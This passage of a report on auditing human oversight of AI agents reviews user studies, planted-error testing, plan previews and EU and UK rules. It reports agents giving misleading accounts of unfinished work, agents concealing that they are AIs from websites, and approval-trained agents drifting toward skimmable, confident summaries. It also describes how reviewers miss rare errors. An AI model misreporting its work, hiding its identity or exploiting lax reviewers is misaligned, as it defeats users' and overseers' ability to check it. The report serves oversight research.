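Auditors can learn which errors are worth planting by watching people use real products. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, reviewed the advertised uses of 102 agents and found three broad kinds: operating other software, creating documents, and finding or analysing information. They then watched 31 people in the United States, none of whom had used an agent before, try OpenAI's Operator and Manus.

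Each participant had 20 minutes for each of two tasks and thought aloud while working. The tasks were planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. Across 62 attempts, the researchers identified five barriers:

- Users did not know what the agents could do. Some put great effort into a perfect first prompt because they feared that a vague one would set off a long and useless run.
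- The agents presumed trust that they had not earned, for example by choosing hotels without asking what kind of room the user wanted.
- They did not adapt to different ways of working. Some users wanted to shape every slide and others only wanted the result. Two asked for a pause or stop button, and some hesitated to send Manus new instructions while it was working, although it accepted them.
- They produced too much output. Manus's running account of its steps went by faster than people could read it.
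- They did not recognise their own limits. Operator kept trying to use slide-making websites that it could not control.

Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error. Operator generally froze without an error message, and many users did not realise that anything had failed. Some blamed their own security settings or inexperience. Yet the average usability scores for each combination of task and agent ranged from 69 to 91 out of 100, and most counted as good or excellent, so these products would easily have passed a satisfaction survey.

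The study cannot show how often users catch errors, because its tasks had no single right answer and the researchers planted no errors. OpenAI has also since merged Operator into ChatGPT agent, so the faults may have changed. The study is more useful as a source of errors to plant, such as a screen that freezes without a message or, as in one of Manus's budgets, a course that doesn't exist.

### Measuring oversight in everyday use

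A laboratory session lasts about an hour, while people may supervise an agent for months. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of automation wears down the attention and skills that supervision requires. A company therefore cannot assume that someone who catches errors in the first week will still catch them six months later, and has to keep measuring this.

A user may be reviewing less carefully if review times fall while approval rates stay the same, or if review times don't rise when the agent's work becomes more complex. Another warning sign is a user who stops asking for more information when the stakes go up. These signs are indirect, since a quick reviewer may simply have become good at the job. Planted errors in everyday work give more direct evidence, and a user who misses one can be given a break, a different task or retraining. The surrounding software would have to stop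 any planted error the user misses from taking effect.

Approval rates are a particularly poor substitute for planted errors and user experiments. Developers may use approvals to evaluate or train their agents, and tired users may approve whatever reads smoothly. Training could then favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, and approvals would rise as oversight got worse. Mitchell and colleagues warn of this in a position paper, which contains no new experiment showing that this feedback loop occurs or that their remedies work for agents.

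They also acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could reuse to judge performance. Goodhart's law also applies, since a measure tends to lose its value once people aim at it. Workers who earn a bonus for catching planted errors may learn what those errors look like and attend less to everything else.

Airports already test their screeners with fake threats. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that inserts images of guns and explosives into X-rays of travellers' bags. Screeners learn at once when they have spotted a fake, and those whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

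### Rare errors, small samples and artificial tasks

In an experiment, a third or half of the runs may be faulty, whereas a good product may make a serious mistake once in hundreds of tasks. This difference matters because people are worse at finding rare things. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that the miss rate in visual search can rise from 10% to 30–40% when targets become rare, mainly because people demand more evidence before they report a target.

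In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, when targets fell from 50% to 10% of the displays, the hit rate fell from 58% to 40% and the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.4%. Calculated from these averages, *d*′ hardly changes, at about 2.3 and 2.4, while *c* rises from about 0.9 to just over 1.4, which means people could still tell targets from other items but had become more reluctant to report one.

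Experimenters can largely accept this objection, because it suggests that their detection rates overstate how well users catch errors. If people miss most silent errors when a third of the tasks contain one, they are unlikely to do better when errors are rare. How much worse they would do is uncertain. Caruso and colleagues cite several studies in which the effect disappeared when people got no feedback on their answers, and users of agents often never learn what they missed. Searching an image also differs from checking a booking or a program.

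Adding reviewers does not necessarily help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When these made up 10% of the images, students missed 51.1% of them on average, and majority votes missed even more. Similarly, at the 39% detection rate for silent coding errors, three independent reviewers deciding by majority would catch only 34%. If any one of them could stop the action, they would catch 77% but also raise more false alarms.

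Planting errors may itself make people more alert. Becker and colleagues added 50 displays with known targets and feedback to 250 ordinary ones, and participants found more of the rare targets in the ordinary displays. The benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones, so planting wrong dates may not help users notice a wrong recipient. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting known cases did not improve detection more than having two people screen each image.

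The samples in these studies are small. If the 71 coding tasks were independent, the 95% confidence interval around 39% would run from about 29% to 51%, and it is probably somewhat wider because nearly every participant did two tasks. This is precise enough to rule out that users catch almost everything, but not to rank similar products. Distinguishing a 40% detection rate from a 50% one takes nearly 400 faulty runs per product at the usual 5% significance and 80% power.

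*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) criticizes much of the research as disconnected from practice because it consists of controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. The coding experiment partly supports this criticism. One participant made less effort because the tasks felt unimportant, while the one who suspected a trap made more, so artificial conditions can bias results in either direction.

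Experimenters can respond by using real products and tasks from participants' own work. They can also go beyond short coding exercises. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, studied people overseeing agents that operate a computer. Some experimental control is still necessary, because in ordinary use nobody has the full list of errors needed to calculate what share users caught.

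### Cost and new releases

Mitchell and colleagues say that most organisations cannot afford to test agents' multi-step behaviour comprehensively, and conclude that people must supervise agents as they run. Auditors can reduce the cost of testing by inspecting the product first and running experiments only on the few actions that would do serious or irreversible harm.

An audit that doesn't measure oversight can miss differences in how much human review products need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. Over 10,000 tasks, that is 960 extra reviews, which a buyer could not have predicted from the accuracy scores.

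Audit results also become outdated as the product changes. Once auditors have built the test accounts, the independent log and the planted faults, they can rerun the product tests automatically for each release. They need to repeat the user experiments with new participants mainly when the interface or the typical errors change. Findings about human attention stay valid longer than product test results, as the continuing relevance of Bainbridge's 1983 work suggests.

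## The case for legal requirements and outside verification

Expert inspection and user experiments both rely on vendors to fix the problems that auditors find. If an auditor shows that a stop button fails in one run out of ten, the company can still leave the button as it is. People who favour legal requirements doubt that vendors will fix such problems when an oversight feature slows users down or reduces sales.

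*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) accepts that companies already have strong incentives to build many of these features, because they make agents easier to use. It still argues for regulation, to keep developers from removing the features "out of convenience, market pressures, or A/B testing". In an A/B test, a company gives two versions of a product to different groups of users and usually keeps the one that scores better. If the travel assistant's maker tested a version without the approval prompt before payment, more users would probably complete a booking, while complaints about wrong bookings might come weeks later and go to the airline. The company would then remove the prompt without anyone there having decided to weaken oversight.

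Feng and colleagues give no example of a company doing this, so their argument rests on incentives. In *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) raises a related worry, also a forecast, that an agent may not be a "faithful servant". An agent designed to increase sales could steer people towards products that suit them less, and personalisation could make the steering harder to notice.

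The evidence about disclosure to outsiders is firmer. An agent that identifies itself risks being turned away, since some sellers, such as United Airlines, ban agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that six of 30 agents presented themselves to websites as something like an ordinary Chrome browser. The makers of one agent, Browser Use, advertised that it could browse "like a human". The vendor and the user may both gain when an agent does not identify itself. The hotel clerk or client dealing with the agent is not the vendor's customer and cannot punish the vendor by switching to a competitor, so market pressure is unlikely to help them.

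### Six interface patterns that a law could require

Feng and colleagues propose regulating what users see and operate. Precedents include laws that require an unsubscribe button in marketing emails and accessible interfaces for people with disabilities. A rule about the interface also affects the software behind it, because a company cannot offer a working stop button without building an agent that can stop.

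To find out what such rules might cover, they analysed 22 systems from research papers, product releases and open-source projects. Each system had to be publicly available or documented in detail, let users interact with it continuously, work through at least two steps, and use tools or carry out actions. The systems include ChatGPT agent, Claude Code, Manus and OpenAI's Operator. Nine of the 22, including the research assistant Cocoa, come from academic papers.

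Three of the researchers divided up the systems. They read the papers, watched demonstrations and tried the products where they could, taking screenshots of interface elements. They labelled each screenshot with the element's function, grouped similar ones on a shared board and discussed the groups every week. They drew six patterns from these groups and acknowledge problems with each.

| Pattern | What the user gets | Weaknesses that the researchers acknowledge |
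|---|---|---|
| Visible thoughts, plans and actions | A step-by-step trace of what the agent is doing and why | The stated reasons may not match the process behind the action; too little detail hides problems and too much overwhelms people |
| Control transfer | A way to pause or stop the agent, or to take over from it | It is unclear what should happen to actions that are under way or just finished |
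| Watch mode | On sensitive pages, such as a bank's, the agent works only while the user supervises and captures less information | The software may miss sensitive pages or interrupt too often; users may watch without paying attention |
| User rules | Standing permissions that users write themselves | Rules may be ambiguous; the agent may nudge users to approve; a malicious rule could switch off safeguards |
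| Editable memory | A way to view, correct, add to and delete what the agent remembers | Developers can hide the controls deep in a settings menu |
| Visible sandbox | A sign that the agent is working in a sealed-off environment, and whether the seal is holding | Nobody has settled how to measure this, and a poor measure would reassure users wrongly |

The researchers compare watch mode to the rule that drivers using Tesla's Full Self-Driving must keep their hands on the wheel, which drivers can do without paying attention. They also suggest a rule on how many clicks it takes to reach the memory controls. They call this a "minimum number of clicks", but a rule against hiding the controls would have to set a maximum.

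The survey shows that developers can build these interfaces. It does not report how many of the 22 systems have each pattern or test whether any pattern helps users catch errors. None of the six patterns is about undoing what the agent has done, and rollback appears only as an open question under control transfer.

Feng and colleagues make three policy recommendations:

1. Regulators should begin with the patterns that companies have least reason to adopt on their own. Many developers already show an agent's reasoning, but few tell users whether the sandbox is intact, so the sandbox should come first.
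2. They should learn from the regulation of dark patterns, which are interfaces that steer people into choices they did not intend. This means bringing technical, legal and design experts together, and testing how a required interface affects users in case it backfires.
3. They should prepare evaluators to check that a required pattern is present and behaves as expected. Candidates include the American and British government AI institutes and independent organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which already test agents before release.

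The first recommendation ranks patterns by missing incentives without considering how much harm each would prevent. The user of a travel assistant would gain far more from a reliable list of executed actions than from knowing the age of its sandbox. The third recommendation is the most useful for auditors because it has them check separately whether a control exists and how well it works.

### What the EU AI Act requires

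The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, contains three sets of duties that relate to oversight. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed some of them in July 2026. The dates below are current as of December 2026.

| Duty | Products covered | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI (Article 50(1)) | AI systems that interact directly with people, including agents | 2 August 2026, not moved |
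| Mark generated content so that software can recognise it (Article 50(2)) | Systems that generate text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026, moved to 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Give deployers clear instructions (Article 13) and make human oversight possible (Article 14) | High-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | Moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
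| The same two duties | High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |

Article 14 comes closest to what an oversight audit examines. It requires that the people in charge of a high-risk system be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it behaves oddly, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, override or reverse its output, and stop it.

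Almost none of this applies to an ordinary consumer assistant. Moving a business trip is not one of the uses in Annex III. The assistant also does not become high-risk as a safety component of another product, because the 2026 regulation excludes systems intended solely for user assistance, convenience or automation. Article 14 therefore does not apply to any of the assistant's five actions, from the cancelled flight to the stored preference. It could apply if an employer used the same software to screen job applicants, but it concerns the people assigned to oversee the system, who would usually be the employer's staff. The instructions under Article 13 go to "deployers", a term that excludes people who use an assistant for purely personal purposes.

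Outside verification is also limited. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently need an assessment by an outside body, so the makers of hiring or credit-scoring software assess their own compliance. A provider may also conclude that its system poses no significant risk despite being in a listed area, as long as it documents its reasoning and registers the system. A company that lawfully sold a type of high-risk system before the new dates can keep selling it without meeting these duties until it significantly changes the design. Companies and regulators may well disagree about which changes are significant in software that changes every few weeks.

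### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

Article 50 applies to the travel assistant. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an agent that makes bookings or handles correspondence must disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. The email to the client would need a line such as "Sent by an AI assistant for Maria Lopez". The duty does not apply if the assistant changes the hotel dates by exchanging data with the hotel's computer and no person is meant to receive its messages. Providers often can't predict whom an agent will contact, so they must design it to identify itself as an AI whenever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person.

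The European Commission also lists disclosures that are insufficient on their own, including a notice in the terms and conditions, a vague word such as "assistant", and a general statement that a website uses AI. Providers can omit disclosure if the AI is obvious, but this exception is narrow. A coding assistant available only to professional developers may qualify, while a help-desk chatbot on a public website does not.

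One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough. The Commission expects more from agents, which should identify themselves to the user again at key steps, such as when they ask for authorisation or report back. It thinks periodic reminders are likely to be necessary where people need to stay aware of an agent's actions and in control of them. These measures are the closest Article 50 comes to oversight, but they disclose only that an AI is involved. The client could not tell from the line in the email whether Maria had read it, and the assistant could comply fully while leaving the email out of its closing message to her. The Commission's guidelines are also not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

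The European Commission's AI Office supervises most assistants whose maker also developed the underlying model, and national authorities generally supervise those built on another company's model. The AI Office can demand information, inspect premises and impose fines. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, 2026), so there has been little time to see how regulators will use them.

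### Consumer law in the United Kingdom

The UK relies more on general consumer law, which applies to many more products. Under the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible for its AI agent's actions just as it is for an employee's, even if another company supplied the agent. It should tell customers that they are dealing with an AI if this might affect their decisions. It should also test the agent before using it, have people check its work regularly, and act quickly when something goes wrong. A business that breaks the law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

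The guidance mostly covers agents that a business uses to deal with its customers, such as an airline's refund agent. One example is closer to the travel assistant. In it, a service's agent asks customers what they want and recommends the cheapest matching deals. The provider must make clear how much of the market the agent searched and any particular limits on the results.

Consumer law thus covers harms that the AI Act's oversight article leaves out. If an assistant misled users about a cancellation fee, its maker could face legal action even if the assistant was not classified as high-risk. But the CMA does not prescribe a preview of the plan, a complete record of actions or an undo button. *The Future of Agentic AI*, a paper from the DRCF, a forum of four UK regulators, points out that users may struggle to follow an agent that compares offers, accepts terms and pays almost at once. A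 business can respond to that problem however it likes, provided that it treats customers fairly, and auditors have little guidance on what a good response would be.

### What public documents reveal

Outsiders need no special access or legal powers to check what companies publish. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) collected such information in *The AI Agent Index*, the first public database of deployed agents, and found that developers were generally open about what their agents could do but published little about safety.

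For the second edition, Staufer and colleagues studied fewer agents in more depth. They began with 95 candidates and kept 30 prominent general-purpose products: 12 chat applications, five browser agents and 13 platforms for automating business tasks. They filled in 45 fields for each product, including how users approve actions, how they stop the agent and whether it identifies itself. Seven researchers divided the fields by type, each covering their share for all the agents, and at least one other person checked every entry. The companies had four weeks to correct the results, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

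Of the 240 fields on safety, 135 (56%) had no public information. This share was highest for business platforms (66%), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat applications (44%). Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields, while Manus and Moonshot AI's agent each had it in one. The researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23 agents.

The findings on oversight itself were mixed:

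- For 21 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI.
- Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop. Four did not, although they act autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. Some business platforms let customers stop only all of their agents at once.
- Ten provided detailed traces with visible reasoning, and six showed summarised reasoning without a detailed record of tool use.
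- Five gave users no easy way to step in between sending a request and receiving the result.

These figures describe the products on 31 December 2025, seven months before Article 50 began to apply. The number of agents without documented disclosure is therefore a baseline for judging the new law, and repeating the survey could show whether companies changed anything.

Staufer and colleagues sometimes opened accounts and explored the interfaces, but they did not test how the agents behaved. They searched only in English and Mandarin, and recorded "none found" when they could find no information and "none" only when they had confirmed that a feature was absent. An agent may therefore have a stop button that the search did not find, and a documented button may not reverse a payment that the agent has already sent. A company could also improve its entry by writing a better help page without changing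 the product.

They conclude that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that governments may need to require structured reporting. Their evidence supports mandatory reporting better than it supports mandatory stop buttons, because they measured missing information, not missing controls. The documents are most useful to an auditor as a list of claims to test, such as a statement on a help page that users can stop the agent at any time.

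### The cookie-banner objection

Cookie banners are the best-known attempt to give people control by requiring an interface, but design tricks still influence what people agree to. EU privacy law requires websites to obtain consent before they track visitors for advertising, and websites responded with pop-ups that many people close as fast as they can. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined the pop-ups on popular British websites and found that only 11.8% met minimal conditions drawn from European law. In an accompanying experiment with 40 people, removing the opt-out button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points.

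Mandatory oversight features could have the same problem. A company required to ask for approval might ask about even trivial steps, then cite the user's approval when a booking goes wrong. Green similarly argued that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms can create a false sense of security and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for faulty algorithms. The Commission warns in its Article 50 guidelines about "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring notices that appear too often. Detailed rules may also lock companies into poor designs. Feng and colleagues expect new patterns to emerge as agents develop, and a law requiring today's six could force companies to keep one that works badly.

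However, the cookie example partly supports regulation. If nearly nine in ten pop-ups failed even minimal conditions, weak enforcement was a large part of the problem, and regular outside checks might have helped. Those checks would not have been enough, since people can click through a fully compliant banner without reading it.

A legal requirement can specify how a product must perform in tests, not just which features it must have. For example, a regulator could require that an assistant begin no new action after the user presses stop, and have a tester press stop in 300 varied tasks. If it worked every time, that would be enough to rule out a failure rate much above 1%. A memory rule could similarly require that a deleted fact not influence later sessions. The EU's 2026 ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent partly takes this approach. It treats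 a provider's safeguards as adequate if they reflect the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images.

Rules based on how well users perform are harder to write. A regulator might require that a certain share of users catch a planted error before an irreversible action, but the result would depend heavily on which error was planted, as it did in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. Companies would have an incentive to argue for easy errors, and a tester whom the vendor selects and pays might agree to use them.

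Someone also has to write the tests. The EU postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems largely because the technical standards were late and national authorities weren't ready. Regulators could start with tests of whether a product stops when told to, deletes data when asked and reports all its actions, because these don't require a panel of users or agreement on how attentive people should be.

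## Does seeing the plan help users steer?

A user who sees the travel assistant's plan can object before it cancels anything. Previews help most when the user knows something the agent doesn't, such as which hotel they like or when the client is free. Previews help much less when a mistaken plan looks sensible, because most people approve it.

### From a preview to joint planning

The simplest form is a preview that the user can only accept or reject. The assistant lists the flight, the hotel and the email, and the user presses "Go ahead" or "Cancel". Someone who likes everything except the email has to reject the whole plan and describe the trip again.

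With an editable plan, the user can delete the email step or replace "book the cheapest flight" with "book a flight that lands before 10 a.m." *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct edits, which the software applies without involving the model, from comments in ordinary language, which the model uses to rewrite the plan. The model may rewrite the whole plan or only a part that the user selects. Auditors should check which happens, because a user who types "use a different hotel" could get back a plan with a different flight too.

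In joint planning, the user and the assistant keep revising the plan as they work. Suppose the assistant finds that the usual hotel is full on 17 March. It shows the remaining steps again, and the user decides to pick the hotel, leave the flight to the assistant and hold the email until both bookings are confirmed.

All three forms depend on what the plan contains. The plan "Rebook flight, update hotel, notify client" leaves out nearly everything a user might object to. A useful plan for the trip would include the following.

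| Content | Example |
|---|---|
| Objects affected | The 10 March flight, the hotel booking, the client's inbox and the assistant's memory |
| Limits | Spend no more than $300 on the new flight; change no other trips |
| Costs | $240 for the new flight and an $80 cancellation fee |
| Assumptions | The client is free on 17 March; the user wants to leave in the morning |
| Points of no return | Cancelling the old flight; sending the email |

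The order of the steps matters too, because an assistant that cancels the old flight before checking for seats on the new one may leave the user without a flight.

### The case for showing the plan first

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, runs code and handles files. If a request is unclear, the prototype first asks a question. It then shows its plan as a list of plain-language steps, which users can edit, comment on or ask it to regenerate. It runs nothing until they accept the plan, and it must get their approval again for any new plan.

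The researchers expect this to help in several ways. A misunderstanding is easier to fix before the agent has spent an hour on the wrong task. Users can also contribute what they know. In one example, the agent plans to look for a laptop charger on Amazon, but the user knows that only Microsoft's own site officially sells it. Some users will also plan better than the agent. Users who have agreed to a plan may not need to watch the work so closely, although this is safe only if the agent keeps to the plan.

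Mozannar and colleagues tested this by having a language model play the user on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires browsing and work with files. The agent, running on GPT-4o, answered 30.3% correctly by itself and 51.9% with a simulated user who had notes on how to solve each question. This is stronger evidence that an informed user helps than that previewing the plan does, because the simulated user could also help during the task and supplied the final answer in 18% of cases. Unlike a language model, people also don't read every plan they are shown.

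Twelve people tried the prototype. Seven edited a plan before it ran, usually to add a personal preference. Changes made while the agent was working succeeded less reliably, and three participants were disappointed that it had not adopted their changes to the plan. One said the agent "had a set idea of what it wanted to do". Five found the plans wordy or disliked steps that combined several ideas. Yet the median plan had only two steps on three of the four benchmarks the researchers used, so a plan can be tiring to read and still leave out the assumptions and costs.

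### Flawed plans that people trusted

A larger experiment was less encouraging. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 online participants six everyday tasks: exchanging currency, repaying a credit card, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking a return flight and planning a week in Japan. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a long-outdated model, and acted in a simulated environment. Three of its initial plans were correct and three were flawed.

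The researchers divided participants into four groups. One could edit the plan, one could check and correct each action during execution, one could do both, and one could do neither. Participants received a small bonus for every good plan and correct result. For each task, they said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. The researchers rated every plan from 1 to 5 and counted trust as appropriate if a participant trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted one rated lower.

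By this measure, trust was appropriate only about half the time in all four groups, so editing the plan made no difference. Participants mostly trusted whatever plan they had. Between 75% and 97% of them, depending on the task and group, had appropriate trust when the initial plan was correct, but only 3% to 27% did when it was flawed.

The share of correct results varied more:

| Task | Initial plan | No involvement | Execution only | Planning only | Both |
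|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Alarms | Correct | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Week in Japan | Correct | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the software could carry out only one action per step, so it dropped one of them. A few participants split the step and fixed the problem. The alarm plan needed no changes, and editing it made it worse. Across all tasks, participants used the "delete step" button 394 times, more than the buttons for adding and splitting steps combined. In the Japan task, the plan was sound, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that did not match the request. Editing the plan could not prevent that, but checking the agent's choice sometimes did.

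The trust scores are hard to interpret because He and colleagues asked participants about the outcome but marked their answers against the quality of the plan. The credit card plan scored 3 out of 5, yet it led to the right result in 78% of fully automatic runs, so trusting it was reasonable. The Japan plan scored 5 but failed in 94% of such runs. The currency plan is the clearest case of misplaced trust, because it never worked unless someone changed it, yet 80% to 89% of the participants who couldn't edit it trusted it. But users could recognise its flaw only if they remembered from the tutorial how the software turned steps into actions. The experiment is good evidence that people trust plausible plans, but it does not show how often they would miss a more ordinary mistake, such as a wrong date.

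Participants who edited plans also reported more mental effort and frustration, and were less confident in the plans. One admitted to mostly leaving the default plans alone because "they looked fine".

### Steering while the work goes on

Two other systems let users change course after seeing some results. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes a document editor in which a researcher and an agent share a list of steps. The researcher assigns each step to themselves or the agent, runs the steps one at a time or all together, and can correct a result before the next step uses it. For example, one participant reran a literature search to cover journals and conferences they preferred, then revised the later steps.

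Sixteen researchers used Cocoa and an ordinary chat interface, both running on GPT-4o, for tasks from their own projects. They rated how easily they could steer each one, giving Cocoa a median of 4 out of 5 and the chat interface 3. Ratings for ease of use and general usefulness did not differ significantly. In Cocoa, participants edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed and spent 34% of the session passively inspecting output, compared with 54% in the chat interface.

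In the laboratory, participants gave the agent almost all the steps, partly out of curiosity. When seven of them used Cocoa for a week, they kept more steps for themselves, especially deep reading and decisions about a project's central idea. An auditor who watches only a first session may therefore underestimate how much control people want. Because the chat interface had no editable plan, Feng and colleagues can't separate the effect of the plan from the effects of the pauses or the editable results. They also measured steering by asking users about it, without planting errors.

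*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring whether users catch mistakes. The researchers first had eight people try an Excel agent that paused after each step. Five hesitated to correct it because they couldn't predict what an edit would do to later steps. The researchers then built PISTA, which begins with an overview of what it plans to do and an editable list of requirements, such as how to treat missing values. It pauses after changing data or formulas, or making a decision that affects later steps. At each pause, the user sees an explanation, the formula and the cells involved, and can ask a question or correct that step alone. If the correction affects later steps, PISTA redoes them on a separate branch and keeps the original so the user can compare the two.

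Sixteen people completed one financial task with PISTA and another with a version without these features, which changed the spreadsheet directly and then summarised what it had done. Both versions ran on Gemini 3.0 Flash, and Google has since released newer models. Participants completed 53% of the subtasks with PISTA and 50% with the plain version. An average of 2.12 problems were found per session with PISTA and 1.75 with the plain version, but these counts include problems that the tool flagged, and the researchers report no significant difference. With PISTA, participants explained the agent's work in more detail and wrote instructions that were less than half as long.

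Several participants described errors they thought they would have missed in a finished spreadsheet. One noticed a decision about conditional formatting that they would not otherwise have checked. Others said the list of requirements revealed discrepancies, including one that would have left a result at zero. Sabouri and colleagues conclude that people caught errors they would have missed in a later review. That conclusion rests on participants' own accounts, because the researchers did not plant the same error in both versions and count who found it. One participant also said that trusting PISTA more meant they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough", which is a warning for auditors.

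PISTA's pauses suit spreadsheets because a user can still change a formula after the agent has entered it. For an irreversible action, such as sending the email to the client, the agent has to pause before acting. The pause is then an approval prompt and has the problems of step-by-step approval discussed in the section on prompts.

### How developers steer before the agent starts

Professional users put much of their effort into preparation. The 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* in July and August 2025 described setting limits before they gave the agent any task. One kept a file of basic project instructions, and another kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Others used the default settings.

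Many developers then drafted a plan with the agent, questioned its choices and broke the job into pieces small enough to test separately. When the agent still misunderstood, one developer wrote the crucial lines of code and let it write the rest. Developers found it hard to judge how much detail to give the agent. One said that an agent told to go from X to Y with a break at T may write code that handles only that trip, when the code should let people set the length of the break.

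Some developers later relied on the plan when they reviewed the work, as if it were a record of what the agent had done. "I just look at the plan," said one, who didn't care what happened in between. But a plan shows only what the agent intends to do, and agents sometimes depart from their plans, as the measurements in the next section show. Checking the plan carefully beforehand could therefore lead developers to review the finished work less carefully. The interviews did not measure how many errors any of these habits prevented. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

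### Why the results differ

The quality of the original plan explains part of the difference. Editing can repair a flawed plan or spoil a good one. Let *f* be the gain in success from editing flawed plans and *s* the loss from editing good ones. Editing raises overall success only if the share of flawed plans exceeds

*b*\* = *s* / (*f* + *s*).

In the experiment by He and colleagues, editing raised success by an average of about 12 percentage points on the currency task and lowered it by about 13 on the alarm task. With those figures, *b*\* is roughly 50%. This estimate is crude because it uses only the two tasks where editing clearly changed the results, but it suggests that as agents get better at planning, asking users to rework every plan could do more harm than good.

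That calculation leaves out preferences, which users know better than the model does. The six tasks had fixed right answers, so participants had nothing of their own to add. Cocoa's users were working on their own research, and people who edited Magentic-UI's plans mostly added their own preferences. A model can't tell from "move my trip" that the user dislikes the airport hotel. The currency plan, by contrast, required knowledge of the software that few users have.

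Other errors arise only when the agent carries out the plan. He and colleagues examined 717 cases in which the plan had the top rating, and 235 of them (33%) still ended in a wrong result. In nearly half of these failures, the agent chose the right action but got a detail wrong. When booking a trip, that could mean reserving the right hotel for the wrong night. Some information also isn't available when the agent makes its plan. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that permission requests can appear after an agent has planned, and that a tool's state may become visible only once the agent has used it. A fare can also sell out while the user is reading the preview.

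### Testing a plan preview

Auditors should first check that the plan controls what the agent does. They change one step, run the task and see whether the action changes with it. Li, Ning and Kong (2026), in *The Default Trap*, provide a careful version of this test. They wrote pairs of plans that differed only in which of two records the agent should look up first, A or B, and ran each plan more than once. The effect of the edit is

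*D* = *P*(A | plan puts A first) − *P*(A | plan puts B first).

On retail tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna looked up A first in 90.9% of runs when the plan put A first and in 0.3% when the plan put B first, a difference (*D*) of about 91 points. Across two models and three types of task, *D* ranged from 67 to 99 points. With no plan, Luna looked up A first in 84.9% of the retail runs, so an auditor who only compared the A plan with no plan would find a difference of 6 points and might wrongly conclude that the agent ignores plans.

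For the travel assistant, the auditor should therefore compare "choose the cheapest flight" with "choose the earliest arrival", because the assistant may pick cheap flights anyway. Each version needs several runs, since Li and colleagues found that two runs with an identical plan gave different outcomes up to 18% of the time. They also supplied the plans as developer instructions, so an auditor still has to test edits made in the product's own editor, which may not reach the agent. It is worth repeating the test halfway through a task, when Magentic-UI's users had more trouble, and checking that the edit changed nothing else.

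An agent that follows the plan may still fail. When Li and colleagues let agents finish whole tasks, the effect of having a plan on the success rate ranged from a 19-point fall to an 8-point rise.

The other test measures whether users notice a mistake. The auditors tell participants that the client has moved to a new office, then show them a plan that keeps the hotel near the old one. They count how many people object before the first irreversible action. As in other planted-error tests, some participants should get a correct version. Here, that also lets the auditors check whether editing makes good plans worse. Another group should review the finished bookings without seeing a plan first, a comparison the PISTA study lacked.

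The auditors can also vary how openly the plan presents the assumption. One version might only list the hotel, while another adds "near the client's office on Mill Street". If many more people catch the error in the second version, the product should display its assumptions. The auditors can also plant other faults from the categories in *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), which include misunderstanding the goal, leaving out part of the task, breaking a limit and putting steps in an impossible order. For the trip, the assistant could move the wrong booking, leave out the hotel, exceed the $300 limit or try to change the hotel dates after cancelling the room.

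## Can users rely on the product's own account of what it did?

When the travel assistant finishes a trip, it sends the user a closing message, and a busy user may read nothing else. Studies from 2026 found that such self-reports leave out most of what agents do, which is unavoidable. They also found that the reports are often misleading when the agent has left part of the job undone, and this can be avoided.

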